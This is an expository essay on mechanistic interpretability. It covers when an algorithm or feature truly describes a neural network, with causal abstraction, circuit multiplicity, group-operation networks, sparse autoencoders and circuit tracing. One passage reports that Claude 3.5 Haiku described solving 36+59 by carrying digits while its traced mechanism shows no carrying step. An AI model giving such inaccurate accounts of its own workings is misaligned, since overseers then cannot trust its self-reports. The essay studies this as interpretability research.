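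The how-possibly part concerns claims about what is necessary. Many linguists hold that children couldn't learn complex grammar from what they hear without strong inborn constraints specific to language. A network that learns the same grammar without such constraints is a counterexample, whether or not it works like a brain. Suzuki and Sugawara compare this to Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. The evidence is mixed so far. One group found that many models do poorly on certain difficult constructions and often learn patterns that no human language has more easily than natural ones. Another study found that models' judgements of sentences are mostly consistent with grammatical structure.

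Language models do well on the first demand of 3M++ when the task is telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but less well when it is predicting how people read. Researchers often measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits, so the second should slow readers about twice as much. But in sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", people slow down much more than surprisal predicts.

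Another problem is that language models usually learn from far more words than children do. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, and a model trained on a trillion words has had more than 10,000 times as many. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, researchers trained models on 100 million words or fewer, and some rivalled far larger models on tests of grammar. However, many of the best went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times. The amount of text also limits the how-possibly explanations. A model that needed a trillion words shows that grammar is learnable from a trillion words, but hardly anyone who believes in inborn constraints would deny that. The BabyLM models are therefore stronger counterexamples.

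On the second demand, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that language models predict a substantial part of the brain's response to sentences. Even untrained models had some success. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the data in 2024 and found that simple features such as sentence length and word position could account for much of the match. Neuroscientists also disagree about where the brain's language areas begin and end, and they know of no sequence of stages comparable to V1, V4 and IT. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that there is no standard yet for a successful mapping.

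The reading times and the amount of training text are evidence against the models, at least as accounts of how people read and learn. The uncertainty about language areas is not evidence against them, since a model could have the right organisation before anyone could check it.

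## When does an algorithm correctly describe a neural network's mechanism?

Neuroscientists can record from only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain, but anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read and change every weight. A full list of the weights would meet both clauses of 3M, as the equations for Randall Beer's simulated agent do, but it would explain very little to a human reader. Someone would still have to decide which weights to group into parts and at what level to describe what those parts do. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with a chip, even though they could see every transistor.

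### Requiring real parts

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal roles. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation of this kind:

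- It is *model-level*, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the program that picks a word from a language model's list of probabilities.
- It is *ontic*, which means that it refers to real entities in the network.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, which means that it follows the causes step by step from input to output.
- It is *falsifiable*, which means that it makes predictions somebody could test.

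The second condition serves much the same purpose as clause (a) of 3M. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match the network's own. If a pupil has memorised the times tables, an explanation that they multiply using quarter squares is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

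The real entities needn't be single neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before finding. They also endorse a saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", since someone who wants to guarantee a network's behaviour needs more detail than someone who wants to nudge it. Craver and Kaplan similarly hold that an explanation is complete only relative to a contrast.

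*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) takes a method of discovery from the new mechanists. Researchers first divide the system into parts or operations (decomposition), then work out which part performs which operation (localisation), and finally build a model from what they have learned (recomposition). For example, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the units that detect curves in an image-recognition network, inferred the algorithm these units use, and set out to reimplement it in a new network built from scratch. Kästner and Crook, whose work Rabiza draws on, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by looking for their functional organisation. On this approach, the useful parts are the robust patterns that sustain the system's behaviour, which may be spread over many neurons.

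That leaves researchers free to propose almost any pattern as a part, so they need a test for whether a proposed part does what they think it does.

### Swapping values between two runs

In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings, and they offer a test for whether an algorithm correctly describes a network's mechanism. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if we can match its variables with parts of the network's state so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

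Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and somebody proposes that it works in two steps:

*S = a + b*,  *output = S + c*

The proposal includes a claim that certain neurons hold *S*. To test it, an experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 7), which gives 16. The experimenter then runs (1, 2, 3) again, but sets the chosen neurons to the values they had in the run on (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, the same change replaces *S* = 3 with *S* = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Other outputs would suggest that the neurons hold something else:

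| What the chosen neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a + b* | 12 |
| *a* alone | 9 |
| *b + c* | 13 |
| All three numbers | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*. They repeat it with many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

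Causal abstraction is a formal framework related to 3M. Matching variables with parts of the network corresponds to clause (a), and the swaps test clause (b) directly. Swaps could therefore be used to distinguish the digital clock from the mechanical one, which a fitted linear mapping couldn't do.

The partial sum may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds *a + b + c* and another holds *a + b − c*. Their average is *S*, although neither neuron holds *S* by itself. In the run on (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 6 and 0, which average 3. To swap in *S* = 9, the experimenter changes the average to 9 and keeps the difference at 6, which gives 12 and 6. Geiger and others developed a method called *distributed alignment search* that finds such combinations automatically. It trains a mapping from neurons to variables so that, for as many swaps as possible, the network gives the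 same output as the algorithm would after the same swap.

### Too many accounts of one small network

An account that passes such tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations, and they did this in two ways.

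First they looked for *circuits*, which are subnetworks that run from the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that matched its activity. The circuits had 45,543 such readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

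They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for groups of neurons that matched the steps of each. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they searched only the sparser circuits. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four brought no further reduction. In a much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

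A circuit that works by itself isn't necessarily what the whole network uses. If a network had two copies of each of two neurons, deleting one copy of each could produce four different working circuits, even though the intact network uses all four neurons. So some of the 85 circuits probably show only that the network has redundant parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that researchers show that any component they leave out makes no causal difference.

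A hand-built example shows a different weakness in the gate readings. Suppose one neuron holds *x + y*, and a second holds 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the first minus twice the second, which is "exclusive or". The first neuron could be read as an OR gate, since it is above zero whenever either input is 1, or as a count of the inputs that are 1. If an experimenter copies its value from the run on (1, 1), which is 2, into the run on (0, 1), the OR reading predicts that the output will stay at 1, because OR is 1 in both runs. The output instead becomes 2. Both readings pass if the experimenter rounds the output to yes or no, but only the counting reading predicts the raw value. A finer measure would therefore settle some ties between readings, at least where the network's activity differs from what the gates imply.

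Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters if several explanations remain tied. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network can use any explanation that allows this. They also compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. But two proposed circuits in one network differ on which neurons matter, and researchers can check this by intervening. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's behaviour on a given set of inputs has a single ideal explanation. Even if they are right, researchers may have no test that identifies it.

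### When any algorithm fits

The experiments on "exclusive or" matched each step of an algorithm with particular neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead allowed any reversible mapping, however complicated. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least for swaps between real runs.

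The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that each layer can be put into a state that leads to any given output. Roughly, the first assumption lets a complicated enough mapping match the activity produced by (4, 5, 7) to the label "*S* = 9", whether or not the network ever adds *a* and *b* first. When the experimenter swaps *S* = 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3), the mapping can translate the result into some state from which the network outputs 12. A mapping could do the same for an algorithm that adds *b* and *c* first. The mapping carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce the output.

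The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, since they don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues studied those experimentally, comparing three kinds of mapping: single neurons, linear combinations of neurons, and a flexible non-linear mapping that is itself a neural network.

One task was to decide, given four items, whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. With the flexible mapping, an untrained network reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent for an algorithm with these steps. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, since the answer is yes or no. In trained networks, the linear mapping did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the intermediate answers were stored. With the flexible mapping, this difference disappeared.

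The other task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Given a text such as "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. The flexible mapping aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with models of every size before training. It also had considerable success with the two smallest models after training, even though they never learn the task.

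The exception was an algorithm for the four-item task that first copies the whole first item. It stayed near 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a mapping that wasn't powerful enough. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it from limited data.

### Which mappings to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, the score for linear mappings rose with the model's accuracy during training and became nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear mappings, but that they can't give an argument for this intuition.

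Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a weighted sum can pick out *S*, the next layer can use *S* in a single step. If extracting *S* takes a ten-layer mapping, the network would need much more computation before it could use *S*, and it may not have enough layers left. It therefore seems reasonable to allow only mappings no more powerful than the part of the network that comes afterwards. This would sometimes permit non-linear mappings, as it should, because there is evidence that some networks, such as recurrent networks that memorise sequences, store information non-linearly.

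Researchers can also check that the network, rather than the mapping, performs the computation. They can fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network and distrust the mapping if it scores as well there. They can also test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Finally, researchers can borrow transform similarity from Cao and Yamins and allow only the strictest kind of mapping that relates separately trained copies of the same network.

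A linear mapping can still match an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Suppose the two neurons hold *a + b + c* and *a + b − c*, and the network's output copies the first. Swapping their average changes the first neuron to 12, so the output is 12, as the two-step algorithm predicts. But the network adds all three numbers in one step, and nothing reads the second neuron. The experimenter has used the second neuron to work out what to write into the first. Deleting the second neuron would expose the mistake, because the output wouldn't change.

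In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised the related worry that swaps can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and others, including Geiger, replied in part that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. That is a fair defence of the explanations' usefulness, but both the 3M criteria and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition require more than that.

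### Two accounts of a network that combines shuffles

Researchers have disagreed about a real network in much this way. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. Mathematicians call a collection of operations that combine like this, and that can all be undone, a *group*. The network is trained to take any two shuffles and output the equivalent single shuffle. It has one hidden layer, and with 128 hidden neurons, about 46,000 numbers describe nearly everything it does.

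Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use matrices, in three steps:

1. Turn each of the two shuffles into a matrix.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. Compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer, and give the highest score to the one that matches.

Adding hours on a clock is a simpler case. Each hour corresponds to a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 is a turn of 420 degrees, which ends in the same place as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The score for a candidate *c* is

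*2 cos(30° × (9 + 5 − c))*

which is 2 for *c* = 2, about 1.73 for *c* = 3 and −2 for *c* = 8.

Shuffles need larger matrices. A group has a limited number of basic ways to represent its members as matrices, called *irreducible representations*. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two of these accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. One represents each shuffle as a four-by-four matrix. The other represents it as a single number, which is 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of two-card swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Chughtai and colleagues also found these representations in the weights and reported that they could extract the product matrix from the hidden neurons.

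Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, apart from the single numbers. Instead, the input to almost every hidden neuron depended only on which of a few sets each shuffle belonged to, such as the set of all shuffles that move a card from place 5 to place 1. (These sets are *cosets*.)

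One of their neurons helps to detect whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place *k*. The second shuffle brings to place 1 whichever card is in some place *j*. The combined shuffle makes the move exactly when *j = k*. The neuron adds one number for *j* and one for *k*:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
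| Number if this is *j* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number if this is *k* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when *j* and *k* are the same. The neuron passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is active in 10 of the 25 cases. When it is active, the combined shuffle doesn't move a card from 5 to 1, and the network can lower the score of every answer that does. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active in the 10 cases where the first neuron's sum is negative.

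Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the signs for one of the two shuffles reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as expected if only whether the sum is zero matters. Replacing each neuron's function with one that makes negative sums positive improved the networks' scores, because a single neuron could then do what had taken two.

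The two accounts agree on the final scores, which is why so much of the evidence fitted both. With the four-by-four matrices, a candidate's score is the number of cards that it and the true answer put in the same place, minus 1. The true answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. Multiplying matrices gives this number, and so does counting the sets that the candidate and the true answer share.

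By Craver's standards, the matrix algorithm was a how-possibly model. It would give the right answers, and parts of it had good support, but "multiply" was a filler term because Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how a layer of simple neurons could multiply two matrices. The coset account was also incomplete, since many different sets of weights would fit it, including some that would give wrong answers.

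### One description for both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. Their description can be illustrated with five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The four-by-four matrix for a shuffle rearranges these points in the same way that the shuffle rearranges the cards. The points' positions along a line through the sphere's center, measured from the center, are five numbers that add up to zero, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A neuron that uses these numbers depends on a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues thought, and takes the same value for every shuffle in a set, as Stander and colleagues thought. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights fit the new description exactly when they fit both of the old ones.

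The description also covers how the neurons work together. Each of the 25 pairs of starting and finishing places has at least one neuron, and all the neurons use the same line. The calculation is then the same for every pair of shuffles apart from the labels, so if the network gets one pair of shuffles right, it gets all 14,400 right.

The new account explains why networks learn one of the group's two representations with four-by-four matrices much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the more common representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

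To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof about each network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that fits the description exactly, then calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is greater than the possible difference, the real network must be right. The proof took about 0.75 seconds, while measuring accuracy by running the network on every pair took about 2.2. The proof can be faster only if the description captures real regularities in the weights.

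Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks on which it failed had neurons that used different lines, or lacked neurons for some of the pairs. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues concede that a better coset-based proof might have guaranteed more. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't fit, and the results still favoured that account. So although the interventions could have refuted the account, passing them supported it only weakly.

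So the new account is a how-actually model of about half the networks, and the others solve the same task in ways that nobody had fully described. The proofs are better evidence than a high swap score because they start from the actual weights and rule out the possibility that the mapping, rather than the network, performs the computation. They would be hard to apply to a large language model because nobody has a comparably exact description of one.

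In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat the original dispute as a choice between theories, and recommend comparing rivals by virtues such as simplicity, unification and success with new data. These virtues favour the unifying account, which Jaburi had also worked on, over its predecessors. But they would have been a poor way to choose between the matrix and coset accounts in 2023, because each was right about something the other had left out.

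### Why training produces these parts

Later work has studied how training produces this organisation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues proved that, for any group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has one). The neuron's weights also take a simple form, so that it depends on a matrix only through one pair of vectors. In Wu and colleagues' account, this pair is a point and a line. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as hours on a clock, the representation that starts out strongest in a neuron is almost always the one that remains, and training suppresses the others exponentially fast.

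This is an etiological explanation, since it concerns how the parts arose, while the 2023 and 2024 accounts concern how they work. It also applies to slightly different networks, because He and colleagues trained on every possible pair and used neurons that square their input. Squaring makes the mathematics easier, although earlier work on clock addition found similar features with the usual kind of neuron. Their theorem predicts the matrices but not the cosets, because it doesn't require a neuron's vectors to come from a small set of points that the shuffles rearrange.

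## Are the features and circuits found in language models real components?

The network that combines shuffles has only 128 hidden neurons, so researchers could study them one at a time. Large language models have far more, and many of their neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for parts called *features*, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define as directions in a network's activity. For example, if a layer has two neurons, its activity at any moment is a point on a plane, and a feature might be the direction "up and to the left".

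One explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. A network can represent more things than it has neurons if each thing has its own direction and only a few are present at once. If this is right, features are real parts of the network, but nobody can find them by looking at single neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder turns a layer's activity *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, which is usually much longer than *x*:

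*f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)*

Training adjusts the numbers in *W_enc* and *b_enc*, and *σ* keeps the strengths from being negative. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activity from the features:

*x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec*

Each column of *W_dec* is one feature's direction. Training reduces the loss

*‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)*

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a *sparsity penalty*, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and *λ* sets its weight. In early versions, *S* was the sum of the feature strengths. A newer design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

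Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the activity is (−1, 1.73), its overlaps with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. The encoder sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves only the second feature, and the decoder multiplies that feature's direction by 2 to recover the activity. But if the first two features are both present with a strength of 2, the activity is (1, 1.73), and the encoder gives each a strength of only 1. So three features fit into two neurons as long as they are rarely active together.

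Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, or they have a language model do this. They often score the label by testing whether a language model can use it to pick out new passages where the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that features consistently scored higher than baselines, even on randomly chosen fragments of text.

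### A substitute for the model

A list of features isn't a mechanism, because it leaves out how they affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, study these effects in a substitute for the original model. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, *attention* moves information between tokens, and a *feedforward block* then processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention and replaced the feedforward blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but they trained it to predict what the blocks put out, not to rebuild its own input. Each feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

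*ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ*

Here *ŷ_ℓ* is the predicted output of the block in layer *ℓ*, *a_1* lists the strengths of the features in layer 1, and *D_1→ℓ* contains the directions in which those features write to layer *ℓ*.

The largest substitute for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts, from a set that excluded those that were easy for the original. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction for the error at every step and fix the attention at its original values. These changes guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

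They then draw a graph of the active features. Each arrow's strength is the activity of its source feature multiplied by a weight, so a feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next one. They prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour it accounted for, and group similar features by hand.

Everything in such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which contains no list of 10 million features. Each feature is a claim that the original model uses a particular direction as a unit, and each arrow is a claim that one unit affects another. These claims correspond to clauses (a) and (b) of 3M, and both need evidence from the original model.

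### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Addition suits this kind of study because the team could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

In the graph, three paths lead from the two numbers to the answer. One deals with the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a *lookup feature* for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the size of the sum, one more roughly than the other, and together give an estimate near 92. The answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

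The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers directly receives one contribution from each, say *p(a) + q(b)*. But

*[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]*

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5. No single feature can pick out sums of 5 in one step, so the model needs an intermediate step.

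The team tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for the 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the old tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Reversing the features for approximate size suppressed the size paths and left the last-digit path alone.

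Researchers at Anthropic also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph has no carrying step. The model may have learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and separately learned to add.

The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. A better test was to reverse the lookup features for 6 + 9, which should remove any carry. Losing the carry would lower the answer by 10, but the model's answers spread over a range of only about 5. This result fits a separate estimate of size better than it fits the model's own account.

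The graph is still far from complete. The largest substitute for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues scored one representative graph at 0.80 for the share of the important nodes' input that came from features rather than error corrections. It scored 0.61 on a stricter measure, the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt through features. The addition graph also does not explain how information about 36 and 59 reached the equals sign, because the attention is fixed.

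### Stable properties

Craver's first criterion for a real part is that it has a stable cluster of properties. The lookup feature for 6 + 9 fits this criterion well. It is active in a regular pattern across the 10,000 sums, and also in texts that aren't obviously about arithmetic. In one of these texts, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

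Other features are active in only some of the cases where a model gives the same output. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. When they enlarged the substitute model, the features became narrower.

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of autoencoder size more systematically by training eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones to see whether the smaller ones would reconstruct the layer's activity more accurately. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest autoencoder, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest. Adding features of this kind usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

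A different problem with the larger dictionaries is that they can combine features the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions. For a blue square, each has a strength of 1, so the strengths sum to 2. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41, and rebuilds the activity just as well. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined feature even if the network never uses it.

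Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

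A feature can have parts and still be real, just as a heart can. But the penalty, rather than the network, may have combined the parts of some of these features. Finding out which ones requires evidence about how the network uses them.

### Different seeds and different methods

Real parts should also turn up when researchers look for them in different ways. An easy first check is to repeat a method from a different random starting point, or *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features on a layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible.

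They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions had the same partner and each was within about 46 degrees of the partner's corresponding direction. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a match this close is unlikely to be chance. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent for autoencoders with 131,000 features. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

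Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Older autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of feature strengths agreed more than TopK autoencoders did. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues reported a more detailed test on GPT-2 with 96 seeds. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. This average isn't directly comparable with the Pythia figure, because the GPT-2 dictionaries were half the size and the researchers compared only decoder directions.

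The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing them still did much less damage to the rebuilt activity and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features were also more often about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

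However, the directions of the unstable features together spanned much the same region of GPT-2's activity from seed to seed, so the features weren't just noise. In such cases, the real component may be the whole region, and the individual directions an arbitrary way to describe it, just as two surveyors can measure the same field along different axes.

Repeating a method can repeat its mistakes, as when many laboratories saw mesosomes because they prepared bacteria with the same chemicals. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of circuit tracing by researchers at five organisations, but these share most of the method. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence, and there is some for how language models add. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons rather than transcoder features, and found that models add by combining rough estimates of size with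 rules about digits. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark started from how models represent numbers, and found separate components for size and for remainders, such as the remainder after dividing by 10.

### Features without training

Labels that make sense to people may not be good evidence that features are real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights to versions with random weights, which had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on all of the models and had a language model label a sample of 100 features from each.

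Trained versions scored higher than random ones in the smaller models, but the scores overlapped in the largest. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token in a trained model's input with random numbers, which were different each time the same word appeared. Features from this version scored close to chance.

A random network can have interpretable features because the text it reads already has structure. Suppose the activity *x* is a sparse combination of directions, *x = Dz*, where *D* holds the directions and *z* the strengths. A layer that multiplies it by random weights *W* gives

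*Wx = (WD)z*

The directions have changed but the strengths haven't, so a feature for the word "lion" is still a feature for "lion". An autoencoder that finds this feature has found something real, but the network didn't learn the feature and doesn't need it.

One difference was that trained networks' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those of random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that good scores don't show that autoencoders have succeeded, not that they fail on trained models.

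Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version, published in February 2026, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. In others, they fixed the decoder or the encoder at random values. On activity from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, the restricted autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones:

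| Test | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretable labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Picking out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is weaker evidence against the autoencoders than it seems, because a direction 37 degrees from its starting point can get up to 36 per cent of its squared length from training, and most of the restricted autoencoders still learned when each feature should be active. But these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

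Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none. As with Ptolemy's circles, fitting the data well was weak evidence that the components were real.

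### Steering

Craver also requires that people can use a real part to change other things. Researchers do this by *steering*, which means raising or lowering a feature's activity while the model runs. Besides the sums, Ameisen and colleagues steered features while the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which should end in "DAG". Reversing the features for "Digital" weakened the features for saying a D, as expected from the graph. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", reversing the features for either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" made "basketball" much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other group of features, as expected if the two groups work in parallel.

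Such results are better evidence than labels, but some of them are almost guaranteed. With the attention fixed, the effect of one feature on the next follows nearly automatically from weights already in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is the knock-on effect on later features and on the output. Even a targeted change in the output isn't enough, because the restricted autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues made such changes just as well.

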